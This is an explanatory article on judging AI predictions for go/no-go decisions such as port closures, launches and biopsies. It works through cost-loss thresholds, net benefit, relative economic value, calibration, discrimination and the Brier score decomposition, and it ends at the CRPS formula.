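# Reliability of AI predictions for high-stakes go or no-go decisions

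## What a go or no-go decision needs from a prediction

A go or no-go decision is a choice between acting and holding back that someone must make by a deadline and that is hard or impossible to reverse. A launch director decides whether to launch a rocket, a county decides whether to order an evacuation, and a medical team decides whether to treat a patient for sepsis or wait. These decisions depend partly on predicting a harmful event, such as a lightning strike or a hurricane's landfall. For a long time the predictions came from human forecasters, statistical tables and physics simulations, but AI systems now supply some of them. These systems learn from past cases to predict outcomes from current data, and they range from neural networks that forecast the weather to language models that estimate the probability of an election outcome.

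The phrase "go or no-go" is common in spaceflight. Typically about two weeks before a launch, NASA holds a flight readiness review, at which teams report on their areas and then give a "go" or "no-go" judgment, as Kohut and Cohen describe in *Getting to “Yes”* (2013). That judgment can still be reversed. *NPD 8610.24C*, a NASA directive on reviews before launch, requires another review at least one day ahead, and NASA conducts the final commit-to-launch poll about five minutes before liftoff. Managers can wait for better data only until that poll. After it, failing to decide has the same effect as a "no-go". Launching wrongly is also a much worse mistake than holding back wrongly, because a rocket held for no good reason can fly another day, but nobody can recall one after liftoff.

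A high probability of danger can mean either go or no-go, depending on whether going is the risky option or the protective one. A high probability of lightning means no-go for a launch, because launching is the risky option, while a high probability of landfall means go for an evacuation, because evacuating protects people.

### Prediction, decision and the port

A go or no-go decision requires a prediction of how likely an event is and an assessment of how good or bad each option would be if the event did or did not happen. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction technology and uses "judgment" to mean working out the payoffs. It models a choice between a safe action and a risky one whose payoff depends on how things turn out. Some organisations divide the work in a similar way. Weather officers at Cape Canaveral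 forecast the probability that the weather will violate a launch rule. That probability excludes some constraints, such as high-altitude wind shear. For these, the officers may report violations or supply data, but the launch provider makes the decision, according to Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs*.

Suppose a storm is offshore and a port's managers must decide whether to close the port. Closing costs 2 million and prevents all the damage from the storm, which would be 40 million if the port were open. The event is the storm hitting the port, and "go" means closing, since that is the protective act.

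| | Storm comes | No storm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Port closes | Hit: costs 2 million | False alarm: costs 2 million |
| Port stays open | Miss: costs 40 million | Correct rejection: costs nothing |

Closing the port costs 2 million whether or not a storm comes, so closing is the safe action and staying open is the risky one. A missed storm costs 40 million, twenty times as much as a false alarm, so closing is cheaper on average whenever the probability of a storm is above 5% (2/40).

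Now suppose that a storm follows on one in ten of the occasions when the port must decide whether to close. That figure is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases in which people use the predictor. Without a forecast, the port would do best to close every time, at 2 million an occasion, because staying open would cost 4 million on average. A good forecast saves money by identifying the occasions when the port can safely stay open. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find more generally that better prediction lets people take riskier decisions and may also increase the variance of the outcomes. A port that trusts its forecasts will save money in most years but will occasionally be open when a storm arrives.

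Real port closures run in stages. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Hurricane Season Gulf Coast Notice* (2025) gives a usual timetable that counts back from the arrival of gale-force winds. Conditions Whiskey and X-ray, at 72 and 48 hours, leave the port open to commercial traffic. Condition Yankee restricts traffic at 24 hours, and condition Zulu closes the port at 12, except for movements authorised by the Coast Guard's captain of the port. As Hurricane Dorian approached, the captain for Hampton Roads, Virginia, set Zulu at 4 p.m. on 5 September 2019, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard sets Port Condition Zulu in Hampton Roads, Virginia* (2019). Such a timetable determines how much lead time a prediction needs, meaning the time between issuing the prediction and the moment it refers to. If ships need twelve hours to clear the berths, even an excellent forecast issued six hours ahead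 comes too late.

### Counting the four outcomes

The names in the port's table are standard in the study of forecasts, with small variations. For example, JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, calls a correct rejection a "correct negative". The share of forecasts that turned out right is a badly misleading summary of a forecaster's record when the event is rare, as the classic demonstration showed in 1884.

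Sergeant John Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) gives his record as 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct rejections. Finley claimed to be right 96.6% of the time, but a critic named Gilbert replied that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Both figures are high because the base rate was low. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of 2,803 cases, under 2%, so nearly all the correct forecasts were correct rejections. Finley raised a false alarm in only 2.6% of the cases without a tornado, but there were so many of these cases that 72 of his 100 warnings were false alarms.

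If Finley's forecasts had been about storms at the port, his 100 warnings would have led to 100 closures, costing 200 million, and his 23 misses would have cost another 920 million, for a total of 1,120 million. The forecaster who never warned would have left the port open for all 51 storms, at a cost of 2,040 million. That forecaster was more accurate than Finley but would have cost the port almost twice as much.

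Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning how much decision makers benefit from using it. JWGFVR's guide gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but hardly any value. Where misses have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, JWGFVR accepts that a forecaster may deliberately warn too often. Stephenson likewise notes that failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than forecasting one that never appears.

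Finley's forecasts were deterministic, meaning that each gave a single value, in this case yes or no, with no probability attached. A probabilistic forecast states how likely the event is. A forecaster who issues only a yes or a no has already chosen, for everyone who uses the forecast, how likely an event must be to count as a yes. If that threshold is 50%, the port receives a forecast of "no storm" whether the chance of a storm is 2% or 40%, although it should stay open in the first case and close in the second. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models, similarly notes that 0.55 and 0.95 are the same yes-or-no prediction despite expressing very different confidence.

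### What goes in and what comes out

People making these decisions use three kinds of AI predictor. They differ in their inputs and outputs, so how a user gets a probability of the event from the output also differs.

**Neural weather models** take current values of wind, temperature and other variables on a global grid and predict their values at later times. They learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, whereas physics-based models compute later states from equations of motion. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made its neural model, AIFS, operational on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the deterministic version runs fast enough to deliver forecasts before the centre's physics-based system, the IFS, and outperforms it at the vast majority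 of lead times and variables.

The port needs more than a single wind forecast. An ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same moment, is more useful because its spread expresses the uncertainty. If 10 of the 50 forecasts, or members, put gale-force winds over the harbour, the raw probability is 20%. ECMWF's AIFS-ENS produces such ensembles. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026) explains that the AIFS-ENS training objective rewards skilful ensembles in which each member keeps a realistic level of variability. The operational version has a grid spacing of about 28 km, so a harbour is usually smaller than one grid cell.

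An ensemble can also be made without training a new model, by perturbing the internal weights of an existing deterministic one. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) tested this on several models. Ten days ahead, the perturbed AIFS trailed AIFS-ENS by only 0.036 on a skill score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than climatology, the long-run record of the weather. The perturbed ensembles fell short mainly on scores that cover several variables together and on the accuracy of their spread, which would matter to a port that takes its probability from the spread. At fifteen days, all the ensembles were closer to climatology in skill and one was slightly worse than it, so a longer lead time gives more time to prepare but a vaguer forecast.

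The neural ensemble is not always more accurate, either. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts with weather station readings, using a score that measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the observed value. The raw AIFS ensemble did about 4.6% worse than the IFS ensemble at one day and 3.7% worse at ten. After statistical correction, though, the AIFS forecasts scored better in the tropics at every lead time. A port would have to know which version it was getting and whether anyone had corrected it for local conditions.

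**Risk scores** are numbers that software computes from the record of one case to indicate how likely an event is within a set period. For example, the software might use a patient's age, pulse, temperature and blood results to score the risk of sepsis in the next few hours. The model may be a weighted sum of a few terms or a large neural network, and in either case its builders fitted it to past records with known outcomes. The record contains only what staff chose to measure and enter, so a missing blood test can reflect a doctor's opinion as much as the patient's condition. Many scores are points on a scale, which rank patients but give no probability until someone has worked out how often patients with each score later had the event.

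**Language models** take a question in ordinary words and give a probability, sometimes after searching the news. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls this judgmental forecasting, as opposed to extending a series of numbers, and gives the example of who will win the 2028 US presidency. The question has to define the event precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports its developers' own finding that their system performs indistinguishably from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. The benchmark's questions come from public prediction markets and established datasets, and may not resemble those a port or a ministry needs answered.

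### Two meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether a prediction is reliable usually want to know if they can safely depend on it for a particular decision. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts a similar engineering definition, under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. Reliability therefore depends on the use as well as the model. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft guidance on drugs from the US regulator FDA, sets out seven steps, the last of which is to determine whether a model is adequate for its "context of use". An earlier step, as summarized in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Documents on Artificial Intelligence for Medical Devices* by the law firm Sterne Kessler, assesses the model's risk by combining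 how much influence it has with the consequence of the decision. The same storm model might be adequate for rearranging a ferry timetable but not for deciding alone whether a port closes.

Forecasters use "reliable" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (2024) defines a forecast system as reliable if, over the many cases in which it assigned an event the probability *p*, the event occurred with a frequency close to *p*. In *On the reliability of seasonal climate forecasts*, Weisheimer and Palmer (2014) give the example of a farmer who plants a certain crop whenever the forecast chance of above-average rain exceeds 80%. If such rain then comes only half the time, the farmer may lose the whole benefit of planting the crop. Calibration is a less ambiguous name for what forecasters call reliability, and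 using it leaves "reliable" free for its everyday meaning.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast safe to depend on, or even useful. A system that always issues the base rate is perfectly calibrated. For the port it would give 10% on every occasion, and the port would close every time, as it would with no forecast. Weisheimer and Palmer give systems that stay close to the base rate a 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, because they do not mislead users but may not help them much. Such a system lacks discrimination, the ability to rank cases that have the event above cases that do not. A badly calibrated forecast sometimes does no harm. If the port is given 60% when the true figure is 30%, it closes, which is the right decision at either figure. Only a long run of cases can show whether forecasts are good. If the port closes on a forecast of 20% and no storm comes, the forecast may still have been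 good.

### The links from input to decision

Several steps lie between the instruments that observe a storm offshore and the captain who closes the port, and a failure at any of them can spoil the decision. The input has to describe the situation correctly, and small, irrelevant differences in it must not push the prediction across the decision threshold, the predicted probability at which the decision changes. The situation has to resemble the ones the model learned from. If it does not, the system or its operators have to detect this and hand the case to a person or a default rule. The predicted probability has to be calibrated and has to discriminate, and someone has to have checked both on cases not used to build the model. The forecast has to arrive while there is still time to clear the berths. The threshold has to reflect what the port stands to lose by closing unnecessarily or by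 staying open in a storm, and the captain has to be willing to act on it, including on the many occasions when a storm is possible but unlikely.

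## How a probability becomes a go or a no-go

To decide whether to close, the port's managers need a decision threshold as well as the 10% storm probability. They can work out the threshold from the costs of the four outcomes.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *a* be the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct rejection, which is what the port wastes by closing when no storm comes. Let *b* be the extra cost of a miss over a hit, which is what it loses by staying open when a storm does come. If the probability of a storm is *p*, closing wastes *a* with probability 1 − *p* and saves *b* with probability *p*. Closing is therefore cheaper on average when

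*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *a*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

For the port, *a* is 2 million and *b* is 38 million (40 − 2), so the threshold is still 5% (2/40). If a storm would do 10 million of damage even to a closed port, a hit would cost 12 million and *b* would fall to 28 million. The threshold would then rise to 6.7% (2/30), because closing would prevent less damage. The rule always applies to the protective option, so a launch director would use it to decide when to hold the rocket.

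In the simplest case, which meteorologists call the cost-loss model, protection costs *C* whatever happens and prevents all of a loss *L*. Here *a* is *C* and *b* is *L* − *C*, so the threshold is *C*/*L*. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives both versions and lists cost-loss ratios from studies of actual decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. All are far below 0.5, so people in these trades should often protect against weather that probably won't come.

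Medical researchers tend to start from the ratio of *b* to *a*, which is 19 for the port. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure, so the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

The rule uses the forecast probability without adjustment, which is safe only if the forecasts are calibrated. It also assumes that the user cares only about average cost. A port that would go bankrupt from a single loss of 40 million has reason to close even when the probability is below 5%, and Richardson suggests that most users are probably risk-averse in this way.

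### Waiting for the next forecast

The example so far assumes that the port must decide immediately. Often it can wait for a better forecast, but protection usually becomes more expensive as the storm approaches. Suppose the probability of a storm is 10%, and closing costs 2 million today or 6 million tomorrow. Closing today is better than never closing because 10% is above the threshold, but waiting might be better still.

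Assume that tomorrow's forecast will raise no false alarms and will catch a share *s* of storms. If no storm is coming, waiting costs nothing. If one is coming, the port pays 6 million when the forecast catches it and 40 million when it does not. The average cost of waiting, in millions, is

0.1 × [6*s* + 40(1 − *s*)] = 4 − 3.4*s*.

This is less than 2 million only if *s* is above 2/3.4, or about 59%. With a forecast that predicted 80% of storms, waiting would cost 1.28 million on average. If tomorrow's forecast also led the port to close 10% of the time when no storm came, waiting would cost a further 0.54 million, and the forecast would have to predict more than about 75% of storms for waiting to cost less than 2 million.

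Waiting makes most sense when today's probability is only slightly above the threshold. At 6%, waiting is better if tomorrow's forecast will catch more than about 20% of storms, but at 30% the forecast would have to catch 98%.

*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) gives a formula for the "expected cost of delayed action", which is the difference in expected value, on the same evidence, between the best action now and the best action later. If the port learned nothing overnight, its best choice tomorrow would be to stay open, because the threshold for closing would by then be 15% (6/40). Staying open costs 4 million on average, which is 2 million more than the best choice today. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if tomorrow's forecast would save at least 2 million on average.

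Regnier and Harr include the option to wait in their models of hurricane preparation. *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts* replaces the choice "protect or don't protect" with "protect or wait", which recurs every six hours as new forecasts arrive. Under its rule, users prepare only if *C* is less than *pL* minus the value of waiting. A fuller treatment, *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006), estimated that planning for later forecasts would save up to 8% at Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, compared with applying the simple threshold to each new forecast. These were conceptual examples, and the saving depends on each user's costs.

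A port that learns to close faster can also wait for a later, better forecast before deciding. Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, examined US hurricane forecasts from 2014 to 2018. For decision makers in some regions who need 48 to 72 hours of lead time, each six-hour reduction in that time can lower the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

### When the event is rare

Most alarms about rare events are false, even when the predictor is good. Suppose an event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and a predictor has a sensitivity of 95% (it flags 95% of the cases with the event) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of the other cases unflagged). Out of 100,000 cases, 100 have the event, and the predictor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 cases without the event, so under 2% of its 5,090 alarms are real.

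Catching every event would barely raise the share of alarms that are real, to 100 of 5,095. Raising the specificity to 99.9% instead would make nearly half of them real. For rare events, the way to make alarms more believable is to reduce false alarms.

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. This one raises the probability of the event from 0.1% to about 1.9%, so acting is right if the threshold is below 1.9%, which means *b* is more than about 53 times *a*. The port's threshold for closing is 5%, so it should stay open. But if moving the most exposed ships cost 0.2 million and prevented 20 million of damage, the threshold for moving them would be 1%, and the port should move them. It is often right to take cheap precautions after a first alarm and leave expensive ones until the probability is higher.

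A seller can make a poor predictor of rare events look excellent by reporting only the hits. In *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026) imagine a group whose model predicted the start of each of the last three large floods to within a day. An agency invests in the forecasts and prepares for a flood that never arrives. The model had predicted ten floods over a period when only three occurred. To expose false alarms, Aitken and colleagues want forecasters to score their models on a realistic schedule, such as every week, rather than only on forecasts that start shortly before a known event.

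### Net benefit

A single threshold settles a single decision. To find out whether a predictor is worth using at all, one has to count the hits and false alarms it would produce over many cases and weigh them against each other. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way of doing this for medicine in 2006, under the name of decision curve analysis. Its central quantity is net benefit:

net benefit = hits/*n* − (false alarms/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

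where *n* is the number of cases and *t* is the threshold. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *a*/*b*, so it converts false alarms into the number of hits that would cancel them out. At a threshold of 10% the factor is 1/9, and nine false alarms cancel one hit.

*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses a hypothetical study of men whose blood tests suggest prostate cancer. A tenth of them have the high-grade kind that benefits from early treatment, and doctors must decide which men should have a biopsy. One option is a further test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Out of 100 men, it would flag 4 of the 10 with high-grade cancer and 9 of the 90 without. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is as good as finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

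The same calculation at other thresholds gives the following net benefits:

| Threshold | Biopsy if the test is positive | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these figures across the range of thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might hold. In this case, following the test is the best of the three policies for thresholds between about 7% and 31%. Those limits are the cancer rates among men who test negative (6 of 87) and men who test positive (4 of 13). A man whose threshold is 5% would want a biopsy even after a negative result, so the test would not help him decide.

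Researchers sometimes use a decision curve to find the thresholds at which a model does well, and then recommend those thresholds. Vickers and colleagues call this a fundamental misunderstanding. The range of thresholds has to be based on the harms of acting and of not acting, and set before anyone looks at how the model performs.

### Relative economic value

Meteorologists usually make the comparison in terms of money saved. Relative economic value, as Richardson defines it, is

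*V* = (*E*₀ − *E*) / (*E*₀ − *E*₁),

where *E* is the average cost with the forecast, *E*₀ is the cost of the better of two fixed policies, always protecting or never protecting, and *E*₁ is the cost with a perfect forecast. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 means that the forecast saves nothing, and a negative value means that the user would do better to ignore it.

Using Finley's tornado forecasts to decide when to close the port would have cost 1,120 million, compared with 2,040 million for never closing it. A perfect forecaster would have closed the port only for the 51 storms, at a cost of 102 million. The relative economic value of Finley's forecasts was therefore (2,040 − 1,120)/(2,040 − 102), or 0.47. For a user with a threshold of 50%, it would have been −0.86, because most of the warnings were false alarms. When never acting is the better fixed policy, as in both cases here, relative economic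 value equals net benefit divided by the base rate.

A forecast's value depends heavily on the user, so researchers plot it over a range of cost-loss ratios. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) did this for Aardvark Weather, a neural model that works directly from raw observations, and for an ensemble they built from it. They tested forecasts of unusually high and low values of variables such as temperature and wind. One day ahead, the deterministic forecasts had positive value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value between 0.01 and 0.89. A port with a ratio of 0.05 would have gained nothing from the deterministic version, whose built-in threshold was too far from 5%.

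Strong winds at weather stations, which are more relevant to a port, were harder to forecast. The ensemble had value one day ahead for ratios between 0.04 and 0.25, so the port would only just have benefited. Neither version had any value from the seventh day onward.

Users with very low thresholds are the hardest to serve. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) found that models provided little value at ratios below 1 in 100 for variables including rain and wind speed. Ensemble size is one limit, since the lowest nonzero raw probability from a 50-member ensemble is 2%. Richardson's calculations for an idealised ensemble suggest that users with low ratios could benefit from several hundred members when the event is rare.

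Published values may also be somewhat higher than users get in practice. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a study of rain forecasts up to six hours ahead, tries every available probability threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result, but a user has to choose a threshold in advance. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, warns that the actual value may be lower if conditions change or if the user chose the threshold from too few past cases.

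### Why a more accurate model can be worth less

As Finley's record showed, the more accurate of two forecasters can cost the port more. It can even cost more than having no forecaster. Suppose two models forecast storms for the port, and storms occur on 10% of occasions. The first model warns of 90% of storms but raises a false alarm on 40% of occasions without one, so it is right 63% of the time. The second warns of only 50% of storms but raises a false alarm on just 1% of occasions without one, so it is right 94% of the time. Following the first model costs the port an average of 1.3 million per occasion, and following the second costs 2.1 million. Closing every time, without a model, would cost 2 million. For a user with a threshold of 50%, however, the second model would be much better.

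Measures of discrimination can also mislead. The most common is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random case with the event above a random case without it. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten leaves its AUC unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would then be told that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy. *Decision curve analysis* describes a real comparison of two prostate cancer models. The model with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was somewhat miscalibrated, so AUC alone could not show which one doctors should use.

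Even when a score rewards calibration, two forecasts with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to a decision, because the score also averages over outcomes that don't affect it. A farmer protecting plants from frost needs good probabilities near the temperature at which the plants die, and gains nothing from precision about warm nights. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, compared a neural ensemble called ArchesWeatherGen with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on simulated decisions of this kind in Europe. Fifteen days ahead, the two had similar scores for temperature. Using the neural ensemble cut costs by up to 15% for hardy plants but raised them by up to 11% for plants that mild cold would damage. Raeth and Ludwig invented the costs because they could find no weather decision with a published cost function, and the forecasts covered only 2021. Still,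 the experiment shows that changing only the temperature that matters to the user can reverse the ranking of two models.

Such a reversal can come from a single bias. Aitken and colleagues describe a minister who chooses a rain forecast for farmers because its average error is small. The model often predicts drizzle on dry days. This hardly affects the average error, but it means the model forecasts more than twice as many wet days as occur. Farmers who need a dry day to harvest are left with few days when they would dare to start.

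### Costs without a price

Many decisions involve harms that nobody knows how to value. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* objects that the profit from a hit and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But net benefit requires only the ratio of the two, which people can often state more easily than either amount. Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which gives a threshold of 10%. Richardson suggests asking people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble on the best or worst one. If the port's managers are indifferent between closing and staying open with a 3% risk of a storm, their threshold is 3%, and they have set it without putting a monetary value on a sailor's life.

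Economists have tried to estimate some of these costs. Gellman et al. (2024) used phone location records to estimate what hurricane evacuations cost the people who leave. This averaged about a tenth of the cost of the deaths, but occasionally exceeded it. PreventionWeb's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a model that also counts injuries and the long-term cost of losing the public's trust. If each false alarm makes people less likely to heed the next warning, then *a* is larger than the cost of one evacuation.

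Some organisations fix the number of alarms instead of choosing a probability threshold. A hospital team that can visit 20 patients a day might visit the 20 with the highest risk scores. This requires discrimination but not calibration, so it suits scores that are not probabilities. But the threshold then moves with the workload. On a quiet day the team visits patients who hardly need it, and on a busy day it passes over patients it would have visited the week before. Organisations can also use costs to decide what share of cases to flag. In a fraud example in Machine Learning Times' *Predictive AI Only Works If Stakeholders Tune This Dial*, blocking the riskiest 3.8% of card payments gives the largest projected saving.

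Others set a limit on misses. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* used modelled storm tracks to work out the effect of such a limit on evacuations. If officials accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, which is at least three unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one. In some places, over 90% will be false alarms. Officials who adopt the limit accept these false alarms without having asked whether the trade is a good one. The share of false alarms also depends on how predictable the storms are, so the same limit implies different trade-offs in different cities.

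The decision is harder when the probability itself is uncertain. Suppose the port's forecasters can say only that the chance of a storm is between 1% and 8%. A manager who uses the midpoint, 4.5%, as a best estimate would stay open. One cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst expected cost is lowest. Closing costs 2 million, while staying open would cost 3.2 million on average if the chance is 8%, so a manager following this rule would close.

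Another rule, minimax regret, compares the options by their largest possible regret, which is how much more an option could cost than the best choice. If the chance is really 1%, closing costs 1.6 million more than staying open. If it is really 8%, staying open costs 1.2 million more than closing. Staying open has the smaller maximum regret, so the port stays open under this rule. The weakness of the first rule is that the port closes more often when forecasters know less, and it would stay closed permanently if they could rule nothing out.

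### The values inside a threshold

A common objection to thresholds is that they make a moral judgement look like a technical setting. Setting a biopsy threshold at 10% means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* likewise describes a treatment threshold as implicitly encoding a ratio of harms. A patient who sees only the label "low risk" can't tell that someone chose this ratio, and so can't disagree with it.

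The reply is that refusing to set a threshold hides the judgement even more. People who decide case by case still act at some probabilities and hold back at others. If the port stays open at 20% and closes at 30%, its managers are behaving as if a storm would cost between 3.3 and 5 times as much as a closure, when the true figure is 20 times. A written threshold would have exposed this mistake, which may otherwise go unnoticed because each decision looks like a reasonable use of experience. Vickers and colleagues add that a doctor cannot use a predicted risk of 40% without knowing whether to regard it as high or low.

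The case for setting a threshold is convincing, but it leaves open whose values should determine it. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) models an evacuation with separate losses for the authority that gives the order and the person who must leave. They may value a death or a lost home differently, and they face different losses if the order proves unnecessary. An authority that mostly fears blame for deaths will order evacuations at a low probability, while a resident who would lose a week's wages may have a much higher threshold for leaving. The resident may therefore reasonably stay home even if both believe the same forecast. Publishing the ratio of harms behind an order would let residents see what they disagree with, though it would not settle the disagreement.

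## Whether a stated probability can be taken at face value

A port with the right threshold will still make the wrong decision if the forecast probability and the actual frequency of storms are on opposite sides of it. Suppose a model often gives a 4% chance of a storm, and storms follow 8% of these forecasts. The port stays open because 4% is below its 5% threshold. Staying open costs an average of 3.2 million (8% of 40 million), while closing would have cost 2 million, so the port loses an average of 1.2 million each time it trusts the forecast.

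Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive a general formula for this loss. Let *q* be the frequency of storms after a forecast of *p*. Miscalibration causes no loss if *p* and *q* are on the same side of the threshold *t*. If they are on opposite sides, the loss is (*a* + *b*) × |*q* − *t*| per case, which for the port is 40 million × 3%, or 1.2 million again. The formula does not include the size of the forecast error, so a forecast of 1% would have cost the port no more than the forecast of 4% did.

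### Calibration and discrimination

A model can have either good calibration or good discrimination between cases without having the other. The table shows four imaginary models that forecast storms on the same 1,000 occasions, 100 of which bring a storm.

| Model | Calibration | Discrimination | Forecasts | Storm frequency after each forecast | AUC | Average cost to the port |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
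| A | Good | Good | 2% (800 times), 42% (200 times) | 2%, 42% | 0.86 | 1.04 million |
| B | Good | None | 10% (every time) | 10% | 0.50 | 2 million |
| C | Bad | Good | 0.2% (800 times), 4.2% (200 times) | 2%, 42% | 0.86 | 4 million |
| D | Bad | None | 2% (500 times), 42% (500 times) | 10%, 10% | 0.50 | 3 million |

Model C's forecasts are model A's divided by ten, which leaves the AUC unchanged. But both of model C's forecasts are below the port's 5% threshold, so the port never closes. Someone who knows only that a model has an AUC of 0.86 can't tell whether the actual risk is 4.2% or 42% when it forecasts 4.2%, and so can't tell whether the port is applying its threshold correctly.

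Good discrimination and poor calibration also occur together in practice. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women whose data were not used to develop it, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Doctors often choose advanced surgery over conservative surgery when the probability of cancer is at least 10%. ADNEX gave 316 women a probability below 10%, and 20 of them (6%) had cancer. Although its probabilities were too low, ADNEX still had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to nobody at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

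### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the usual way of splitting it. Among all the cases that received the same forecast *p*, let *q* be the frequency of the event. The average squared error in this group is

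*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The Brier score is therefore proper, meaning that it is lowest, on average, when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Some plausible measures, such as absolute error, are not proper. If the true chance of a storm is 8%, a forecast of 0% has the lowest average absolute error.

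Averaging over all the groups, with *w* for each group's share of the cases and *r* for the base rate, gives

Brier score = Σ*w*(*p* − *q*)² − Σ*w*(*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how far the storm frequencies in the different groups are from the base rate, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the base rate, so no forecaster can change it. The four models score as follows:

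| Model | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| D | 0.054 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.144 |

Model C scores slightly worse than model B, which gives the base rate every time. By the standard in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), model C is not useful, because its miscalibration exceeds its resolution. Yet anyone who learned to multiply its forecasts by ten would have model A. This is visible only when the score is split into components such as miscalibration and resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general.

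Two forecasters can have equal Brier scores and still cost the port very different amounts. Suppose the chance of a storm is 8% on 300 of the 1,000 occasions. One forecaster gives 4% on these occasions and the other gives 12%, and they agree on the rest. Both are off by four percentage points, so their Brier scores are equal. The port correctly closes when the forecast is 12%, but it stays open when the forecast is 4% and loses 1.2 million each time. Over the 300 occasions, the first forecaster costs the port 360 million more than the second.

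The Brier score cannot distinguish between these forecasters because it covers users with every possible threshold. According to *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), the part of the score not due to miscalibration equals the expected loss over a whole range of costs, if each user picks the best threshold. A port with one threshold has to look at the forecasts near that threshold.

If the forecast is a whole distribution of wind speeds, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). At each speed *x*, it takes the forecast probability *F*(*x*) that the wind will be no stronger than *x*, and compares it with 1 if the wind was in fact no stronger and with 0 if it was. The score adds up the squared differences over all speeds:

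CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*,

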